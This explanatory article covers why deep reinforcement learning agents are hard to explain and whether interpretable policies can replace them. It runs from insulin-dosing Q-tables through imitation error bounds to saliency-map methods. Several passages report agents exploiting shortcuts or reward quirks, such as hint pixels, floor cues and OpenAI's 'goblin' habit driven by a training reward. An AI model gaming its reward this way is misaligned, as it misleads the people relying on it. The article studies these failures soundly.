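# Why deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to explain, and whether interpretable policies can serve in high-stakes use

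## Reinforcement learning and what it means to explain a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned. Such agents have mastered Go and a range of Atari video games, and researchers have applied reinforcement learning to robots, simulated driving and the treatment of sepsis, HIV and diabetes. The network turns an observation into an action using thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a doctor or engineer cannot tell why the agent acted as it did by reading them. Explainable reinforcement learning is the attempt to provide explanations that people can understand. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250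 papers and found no consensus among earlier surveys on how to classify work in the field.

Many of its tools come from supervised learning, the simpler setting in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A developer collects, say, chest X-rays together with radiologists' diagnoses, and fits a function that predicts the diagnosis from the image. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the right answers. A developer who also wants a readable model can build that wish into the training. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as

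$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f), \quad \text{subject to InterpretabilityConstraint}(f)$$

Here $z_i$ is one of the $n$ examples and $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models considered. The penalty might count the leaves of a decision tree, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller tree. All the examples exist before training starts, and a diagnosis for one patient has no effect on the next patient's X-ray.

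### An agent that doses insulin

Rudin and colleagues introduce reinforcement learning with the example of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. People with the disease produce too little insulin and have to take it by injection or pump. At each time step, the agent observes the patient's state, which includes diet, exercise and weight, and chooses an action, the amount of insulin to give. The reward is positive if blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative if it isn't, but nobody tells the agent the correct dose. Each dose changes the patient's blood sugar, which changes the next state.

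A policy, $\pi$, maps states to actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, $\pi(s) = a$, and a stochastic one gives each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. This requirement is hard to meet when the state describes a patient. Rapid-acting insulin peaks one to two hours after delivery (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*), so a state that records current glucose but omits recent doses lacks information needed to predict future glucose.

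The agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is +1 for a blood sugar reading in range and −1 for a reading outside it. A large dose brings the first reading into range but makes the next two too low (+1, −1, −1), while a smaller dose leaves the first reading too high but brings the next two into range (−1, +1, +1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the large dose has a return of 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −0.71 and the smaller dose has a return of +0.71. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the returns are +0.25 and −0.25, so the large dose is better. Only the discount factor has changed, so part of the reason for a dose can be a setting that isn't in the patient's data.

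Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent works with expected returns. The value function gives the expected return from a state under a policy, and the Q-value gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

The Q-value allows a comparison between the dose the agent gave and a dose it could have given. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, approaches those values by correcting an estimate after every step:

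$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which adds the reward $r$ just received to the highest discounted estimate in the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close.

Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes*, ran Q-learning on the hospital records of 87 patients. They described a patient by three levels of long-term blood sugar, 17 of body mass index, two of physical activity and three of alcohol use, which makes 306 states. The agent could choose among six dose ranges of a long-acting insulin, so everything it learned fits in a table of 1,836 Q-values. In 53 of 60 test cases, the physician's actual dose fell inside the range the agent recommended.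 That figure measures agreement with physicians, not whether the patients' blood sugar would have improved.

Anyone can look up a row of such a table. In the published test cases, an active patient with moderately controlled blood sugar, low alcohol use and a body mass index just under 25 gets 6 to 15 units. The same patient with an index just over 25 gets 20 to 30, skipping the range in between. Readers can see this jump in the table, but they can't tell from the table alone whether it reflects physiology or chance patterns in 87 patient histories.

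### What "deep" adds

A table needs a row for every state, so it stops working when there are too many states or the states are continuous. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs estimated Q-values or action probabilities. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026), for example, uses a deep Q-network, which approximates Q-values in this way, to recommend insulin doses from continuous glucose readings. Because what the network learns from one state changes its output for others, it can produce an answer for a state that never occurred in training, but it has no separate row for each state that someone could look up.

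Insulin dosing by reinforcement learning is still mostly research. In simulated patients, the method in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) cut a measure of blood-sugar risk by 15% compared with a commercial benchmark. Products on the market use older control methods. CamAPS FX, for example, forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and adjusts the insulin infusion every 8 to 12 minutes (*Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Al-Dhaleai and colleagues list transparency, safety validation and the lack of long-term clinical evidence among the barriers that learning systems still face.

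### Four distinctions

A local explanation covers one decision, for example why the agent gave 12 units at nine o'clock, while a global explanation covers the policy as a whole, for example how it treats people who exercise. Saulières adds a target that supervised learning lacks, a particular run of interactions between agent and environment, such as one patient's bad night.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, whereas an interpretable policy can be read directly. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) describes interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explanation as an active operation on it. The same model can serve either purpose, depending on how it is used. Suppose a developer trains a small decision tree to imitate a network. If the network goes on treating patients and the tree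 is used only to explain its choices, the tree is a post hoc explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a tree explains the approximation rather than the original policy. If the developer discards the network and lets the tree choose the doses, the tree is an interpretable policy, and any difference from the network bears on how well the tree performs, not on whether it explains the policy accurately.

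How closely the tree copies the network is its fidelity. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compute it as the percentage of states in which copy and original choose the same action. With $\hat\pi$ for the copy and $N$ sampled states, the share is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\big]$$

Faithfulness is a stronger property than fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Fidelity establishes faithfulness only if models that always make the same decisions also reach them in the same way. This assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, is false for reinforcement learning. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) demonstrates policies that behave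 identically on a task but have different internal representations. A tree that matched one of these policies in every state they visit would match them all, but it could hardly describe how each one works internally.

Researchers have other tests of faithfulness, such as erasing the inputs an explanation marks as important and checking whether the decision changes, but they have not agreed on one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each test down into the comparisons it makes, how it scores them and how it combines the scores. Existing tests differ in these choices. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. They apply the same standard to readable models, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be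 verified.

Researchers disagree about what makes a policy readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, include a policy small enough for a reader to try this. The task is MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to climb out. The policy computes three scores from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$ and takes the action with the highest score.

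| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | $0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$ |
| No push | $-0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630$ |
| Push right | $-0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$ |

Near the valley floor, at $p = -0.5$, with the car rolling right at $v = 0.01$, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. With the car rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can simulate this policy, but they need to try a few states and know something about the task to see that it pushes the way the car is already moving, and that this is a sensible way to build up speed.

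Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one decision, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches but each decision follows only one path. He concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. The inputs also matter. A reader can understand position and velocity, but the trees in Qian and colleagues' study branch on 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the game screen, so a person can follow every branch without knowing what the numbers measure.

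Some researchers instead use "simulatability" to mean how well people predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) does. This tests the explanation, so a model that nobody could work through by hand might still pass.

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a good answer, but the highlights would have no connection to how the system reached it. Asking doctors whether an explanation seems reasonable therefore measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that agents that produce fluent, human-style rationales may increase trust without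 grounds for it.

### The tenth grand challenge

Rudin and colleagues would rather avoid post hoc explanation altogether. They argue that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin had already proposed barring black-box models from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model does as well. Their evidence comes from supervised learning, mainly from tabular data with meaningful variables, where most algorithms perform about equally well, and from image recognition. Reinforcement learning was the last of the ten open technical challenges they listed in 2021. They then knew of no general, well-performing method that made a deep agent's actions or intent transparent, and progress had been in post hoc approximations instead.

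They divided the challenge into three questions, including which constraints would produce a policy that is both accurate and interpretable. Trees over logical statements such as "block 1 is on block 2" are readable, but a person or another program must first turn raw observations into those statements. They also asked whether an interpretable model's explanations could capture the longer-term consequences of actions, which is harder when decisions come in sequence.

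Another question is under what assumptions there exists an interpretable policy that performs as well as the black box. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2018 method that searched for policies written as short, readable programs. These programs performed slightly worse than the networks the method started from. This may be because the method approximated a network instead of learning a readable policy directly, or because no short program does the task well. A developer who can't tell which explanation is right doesn't know whether to keep looking, so Rudin and colleagues wanted a simple test to run before the search begins.

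The remaining question is whether the state space can be simplified or interpreted. One study worked with far fewer states by computing a treatment policy only at the points where clinicians had treated patients differently, instead of at every time step.

Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 simplified policies by imitating trained networks. They found that a more interpretable policy did not necessarily earn less reward, and sometimes earned more, but that no type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability across tasks. These results give some support in reinforcement learning to the claim that simple models do as well as complex ones, but a developer still has to check whether it holds for the task at hand.

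## What changes when decisions come in sequence

Each action affects which states come next, so two policies that agree almost everywhere can still end up in different states. Comparing a simple policy's choices with a network's one state at a time is therefore not enough to show whether the simple policy does as well. This dependence between decisions also makes agents harder to explain. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) attributes the shortage of work on explaining these agents to delayed rewards, the problem of working out which earlier action earned a reward, and data that are not independent and identically distributed. Much of machine learning assumes that data are, meaning that every example comes from the same source and no example affects another.

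### Four differences from supervised learning

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) names four differences that matter for explanation and illustrates them with a small gridworld. An agent has to pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user sees the agent move right and asks why.

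The states an agent meets depend on its earlier actions. Suppose an agent carrying a blue key moves right, towards the blue lock. With a key of another colour, it might have needed to move differently from the same square. If a user asks why the agent moved right, one answer is therefore that it picked up the blue key several steps earlier.

The lock the agent has yet to reach can also explain why it moves right. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that an explanation can't always be limited to the current time step, because the causes of a decision may be in the past or the future. A future event can't literally cause a decision. The agent moves right because similar moves led to open locks during training, and pointing to the lock is a short way of saying so.

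Goals and plans can also belong in an explanation, alongside the features of the input. In Gajcin and Dusparic's illustration, the agent crosses ice on its way to the lock because it prefers speed to safety. That preference comes from the rewards. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and crosses two squares of ice, while a detour around the ice takes 14. If the agent loses one point per step and has a 5% chance of losing 20 on each ice square, it loses two points on average from the ice and four from the detour's extra steps, so crossing is better. If the penalty is 50, it loses five points on average from the ice, so the detour is better. The board looks the same in both cases, so, as with the discount factor in insulin dosing, the input alone doesn't show why the agent took the risk. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) likewise argues that interpreting inputs is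 not enough when the reward stands for a goal.

The last difference is in the training data. Some explanation methods for supervised learning draw on the training set, for example to find realistic variations of an input. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no fixed training set, because it generates its own data as it learns. If the gridworld agent starts favoring the blue key early in training, it will collect few records of carrying any other key. Some agents do learn from a fixed set, as the insulin agent did from hospital records. But physicians chose the doses in those records, so the records contain little about doses they avoided.

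### Which states arise

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the dependence of states on actions a precise form. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the probability distribution over states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions. Averaging over an episode of $T$ steps gives the state distribution:

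$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

It gives the share of time that the agent spends in each state when $\pi$ is in charge.

Two gridworld policies can differ only at the square where the path over the ice and the detour split. They choose the same action in nine of the ten states along the icy path, so a tester who sampled those states would report a fidelity of 90%. But the first policy spends a fifth of its steps on ice, while the second avoids the ice entirely and visits squares on the detour that the first never reaches.

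Nobody can work out the state distribution from a policy alone, even a simple policy, because the distribution also depends on how the environment responds. Ross and colleagues assume that the environment's dynamics are unknown and complex, so they can sample the distribution only by running the policy. Someone reading a short decision tree can know exactly what the agent will do on the ice without knowing how often it will be there.

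### How errors accumulate

The state distribution matters most when one policy imitates another, as when a developer trains a readable copy of a network. Suppose the copy chooses a different action from the original in 1% of the states that the original visits, and that these errors are independent. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

so a copy with 99% fidelity departs from the original in about 63% of episodes.

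The cost depends on what happens next. If the copy recovers at once, each error costs one step, and the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step per episode. If it never recovers, every step from the first error on is lost. Step $t$ is lost when an error has occurred by then, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37 \text{ steps}$$

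Two general bounds correspond to these cases. Write $J$ for the expected total cost of an episode in which each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi$ for the original and $\hat\pi$ for the copy. If the copy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states the original visits, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T^2\epsilon$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) introduced this quadratic bound. It holds because the copy makes $T\epsilon$ errors on average while it stays on the original's path, and no error can lose more than the $T$ steps of the episode. In the example, the bound is 100 steps, which is the whole episode, so it isn't informative. The growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. A copy that errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers loses about 4.9 steps in an episode of 100 and 18.8 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the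 loss.

Ross and colleagues show when the loss grows only linearly. They imagine handing control back to the original, first for the last step of the episode, then for the last two, and so on until the original runs everything. Each change replaces one choice by the copy with the original's choice, and the original handles whatever follows. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the original takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the changes gives

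$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + uT\hat\epsilon$$

In the gridworld, a step in the wrong direction on open floor might add two steps, the wrong one and the one to return, so $u$ would be 2. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

The error rate $\hat\epsilon$ in the linear bound is measured over the states that the copy visits, and it can differ greatly from $\epsilon$. If the copy that never recovers also chooses wrongly at every step after its first error, it errs in 1% of the original's states but in 37% of its own. The fidelity formula averages over sampled states without specifying whether the original or the copy visited them, so a reported figure means little unless the tester says which. Some imitation algorithms address this problem by querying the original for its action in states the copy has reached.

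A policy can do badly in unfamiliar states even if it wasn't trained by imitation. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. The agent succeeded in 98.6% of runs with the reward in the south, but in only 23.0% when they moved it to the north.

Later work suggests that imitation need not suffer as much from long episodes as the quadratic bound implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies behaviour cloning, which trains a copy to predict the original's actions from recorded episodes. The copy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the action the original took, rather than with a count of wrong actions. The paper proves that if the original is deterministic and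 the copy uses the same parameters at every step, the copy's shortfall in total reward grows only linearly with episode length for a given number of recorded episodes. If the original is stochastic, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that length alone would not change the total, the copies did no worse on longer episodes.

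This is compatible with the arithmetic above, which holds the error rate per step fixed. Longer episodes give a copy more to learn from, and with a suitable loss its error rate can fall enough to compensate for the extra steps. The guarantee also assumes that the copy comes from a family of policies that includes the original. A large network imitating another network may nearly meet this condition, but a tree with a dozen leaves usually can't reproduce a network exactly, so some error will remain however many episodes the developer records.

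### Five things to explain

Researchers use finer categories of explanation than local and global. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines three surveys of the field, including those by Saulières and by Milani and colleagues, and sorts the methods by what they are meant to explain.

| Target | Example question in the gridworld | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent move right at step 12? | 105 |
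| Trajectory | Which steps in this episode decided the outcome? | 11 |
| Policy | How does the agent choose its moves in general? | 192 |
| Objective | Is the agent after speed or safety? | 3 |
| Learning | Why did training produce an agent that crosses ice? | 17 |

The counts are incomplete because Rachum and colleagues left out work that mainly aims to build trust, verify safety or summarise policies. They also note that many papers don't state their target explicitly. Still, the imbalance is large. Trajectories, the target most specific to sequential decisions, account for about 3% of the total. The policy count is high partly because it includes readable policies. Saulières alone lists 54 works that build one directly and 34 that train one as a copy.

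An experiment with agents based on large language models suggests what a trajectory explanation might add. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) first explains a simple classifier of job advertisements by scoring how much each word contributed. The ranking of words stayed fairly stable when the researchers disturbed the input, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The paper then examines agents doing airline customer-service tasks such as rebooking a flight. Without being given the outcome, another language model checked the log of each run for six kinds of fault. It found that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Such an agent might, for example, keep acting on a constraint that no longer holds, and the damage shows only several steps later.

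Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that scoring input features can't reliably locate failures in an agent's run, but their evidence is limited. They applied the scoring method to a separate model that predicted success from the six kinds of fault, rather than to the agent's own choices. A method that receives only a list of faults can't identify the step where a run went wrong. The log reader's flags are also only correlated with failure, since a difficult task could cause both the lost state and the failure.

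### Behaviour across many episodes

Rachum and colleagues argue that none of the five targets covers a behaviour, by which they mean a pattern of actions that recurs across episodes. They describe a music recommender with access to millions of songs. It works well, except that it responds to 10% of queries by playing *The Final Countdown* by Europe. Its operators would urgently want to know why. No single response needs explaining, because the song itself is fine. An explanation of the whole policy would be too broad, because most of what the recommender does is not in question.

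They define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy,

$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the recommender, a measure in the style of their examples would be

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\pi(\textit{The Final Countdown} \mid o)\big]$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ a fixed collection of user queries. Its value would be about 0.1, and the operators could then ask why $m(\pi)$ is so high. The definition allows for behaviour that comes in degrees and for behaviour limited to certain situations. A measure of tailgating, for example, would use only observations in which the car ahead is close.

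Fixing the observations in advance lets researchers compute the measure without running the policy and work out how each weight in the network affects it. But it brings back the problem of the state distribution. A policy may have arbitrary action probabilities for observations it never encounters, and these would distort a measure that includes them. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that one policy might start to overtake 20 metres behind another car and a second policy at 10 metres. A measure built around the first distance could miss the second policy's overtaking entirely.

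They tried the definition in a driving simulator, where they measured the agent's tendency to crash as its average probability of taking the dangerous action in six hand-picked situations, each of which had led to a collision within two steps. During training, the agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping right. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the added penalties. The researchers could see this from the rewards without any special method. They outline how three existing explanation methods could be adapted to explain a behaviour measure, but leave building and testing the adapted versions to others.

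OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real behaviour of this kind, in which its language models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. A single mention was harmless, and only the frequency was odd. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. A "nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses outside the nerdy personality. OpenAI found the cause by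 counting mentions across many responses and then examining the training process, and could not have found it by studying one answer.

### The case for using the same tools

Despite these differences, Gajcin and Dusparic write that the opacity of a reinforcement learning agent "stems from the same source" as that of a classifier, because both use a black-box model that turns many input features into one output. A method that explains a classifier's prediction can therefore explain an agent's choice of action in a given state, and researchers have used saliency maps and other feature-scoring methods in this way.

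The Markov property strengthens this argument. If the state contains everything about the past that matters, then it already shows that the agent holds the blue key, and the policy can choose a move without a record of the pickup. A typical trained network also doesn't take the reward function as an input. The rewards shaped its weights during training, and afterwards the weights and the input determine the output. Asking only what in the present state made the network choose "right" is therefore the same kind of question as asking what in an X-ray led to a diagnosis.

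Even a correct explanation of one action may leave out what the user wanted to know. Déletang and colleagues built a maze in which a tile at the start, either grass or sand, signals which way to turn at the far end. They tested one agent with internal memory and one without, both of which could see only one tile around them. Each reached the correct end in at least 97% of runs. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position recorded which tile it had seen. When the researchers pushed the agents over to the opposite wall, the one with memory still reached the reward in 99.6% of runs. The one without memory reached it in 10.7% of runs after one type of tile and 0.4% after the other. An explanation of that agent's final turn based on its current input could correctly cite the wall but omit the tile that had sent the agent there.

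The researchers could run this test because they had a simulator, which gives reinforcement learning an advantage over learning from a fixed dataset. An analyst can rewind an episode, change one thing and rerun it to see where the agent ends up. In another maze, Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in episodes where the type of floor always matched the side the reward was on. While the floor still matched, the agent went left in 99.6% of the runs with the reward on the left. When they set the reward's location independently of the floor, that figure dropped to 53.6%, close to chance. The agent had learned to follow the floor. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor and location, stayed at 99.6%.

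Such tests also guard against explanations that assume the agent has a sensible goal. Déletang and colleagues compared two agents in a room with a key, a door and a reward behind the door. One fetched the key only when the door was closed. The other, which had trained only in rooms with closed doors, always fetched it. Both got the reward. "It took the key to open the door" is a reasonable explanation for the first agent but not for the second, which took the key even when the door was already open.

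Researchers may have no simulator when an agent acts in the real world or a company restricts access to its system. Déletang and colleagues tried to do without one in a task where one of two gates opens at random, and each leads to a room with a red and a green reward. From a single episode in which an unknown agent took the red reward, they calculated a 99.2% probability that it would also have taken red had the other gate opened. They had to assume that the agent was one of two types, red-loving or green-loving, and train examples of both for comparison. Without a suitable group of known agents, they write, nobody can make such claims meaningfully. An insulin agent raises the same difficulty, because no one can return a patient to nine o'clock and try a smaller dose. Researchers can try the smaller dose on a simulated patient, but the result is only as good as the simulation's match to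 the real patient.

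## Crediting the input: saliency maps and Shapley values

Even without a simulator, an analyst can change the input to an insulin agent's network, such as by hiding the exercise record, and see whether the recommended dose changes. Feature attribution methods build on this idea by scoring each part of the input for its effect on the network's output. When the input is an image, the scores form a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts with the most effect.

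### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen. At each step the network receives an 80-by-80 greyscale frame and outputs an estimate of the state's value and one number per action, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

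The method starts by blurring a small patch of the current frame. For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$ of frame $I_t$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and the mask $M$ is highest at the centre of the patch and fades to zero a few pixels away. If the patch contains the ball in Pong, the blur smears the ball over its surroundings, so the network has less precise information about where it is. A plain grey square would hide the ball too, but it would add edges that the network might react to.

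The next step is to run the network again on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were, and measure how far the logits move:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, $I_{1:t}$ for the original frames and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the last one altered. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 reruns per frame, then enlarged the resulting grid to cover the screen. They made a separate map for the value estimate in the same way.

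Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because Pong is deterministic, and had overfitted to this opponent. But the network has a memory and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the map would look much the same if the agent were predicting the ball's position from earlier frames. When the researchers instead weakened the agent's memory by 1%, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

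In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the method on agents they had given a shortcut. They trained the agents to predict an expert agent's moves, and encoded each move in the brightness of a few "hint pixels" added to the top of the frame. For control agents, the hint pixels were random. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 35.5% of the students chose the control agent, compared with 58.1% with the maps.

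This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a shortcut when the agent relies on a cue in a separate part of the screen. It is weaker evidence that a map can expose shortcuts involving objects a good player would watch anyway. One Pong agent relied on such a shortcut while its map looked sensible.

### Isolating the chosen action

The formula adds up changes across all the actions, so a patch can score highly without affecting the agent's choice. For example, in one chess position the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so it gets a high score.

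SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, is a method designed to fix this. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, first apply a softmax to the Q-values, which gives each action a share $P(s,a)$ that depends only on how it compares with the others. If $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ the altered state, the drop in its share is

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

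If removing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, then $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues also want to discount features that matter mainly to other moves. In the same position, removing a black pawn would make a different bishop move attractive. They therefore compare the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity measure $K$:

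$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. Suppose an agent scores three actions 2, 1 and 0 and takes the first. We treat the scores as both logits and Q-values so that both formulas apply.

| Effect of altering the patch | New scores | Greydanus score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every action by 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
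| Lowers the chosen action by 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Raises the third action by 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0.48 |

The two methods rank the patches differently. SARFA ignores the first patch, which has no effect on the choice, and ranks the second highest. It lowers the third patch's score, but not to zero, because altering that patch would also change the agent's action.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA maps and 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method. They solved 25% with maps from a third method, which measures only the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, although the paper's text describes those maps as slightly better than none. A map that marks the pieces involved in the winning move is a hint, so the study shows that SARFA gives better hints. Stockfish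 finds moves by searching through possible continuations, and the study doesn't show that the maps describe that search.

SARFA shares some limits of the general approach. In chess it removes pieces, so it can't credit an empty square, though open files often matter. It also alters one feature at a time, so it ignores how features work together, which Puri and colleagues acknowledge may produce incorrect maps.

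### From pixels to strategies

Researchers have mostly used saliency maps to support claims about what an agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. All 46 treated the marked regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment. One of those experiments tested an agent that seemed to have memorised routes through Ms Pac-Man. The researchers placed an extra pellet next to a familiar route, and the agent went past without collecting it.

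Some other claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would prove this false. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can contradict the claim.

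The experiment also has to change the state of the game, not just the pixels. An Atari game stores its state, such as the position of every brick, and draws the screen from it. Blurring a patch changes the pixels but not the state, which produces a picture that the game would never draw. The network's response to such a picture may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the state and let the game draw the new screen, using ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that allows this. An edit to the state can still change more than intended. For example, moving the player may also change which enemies are close.

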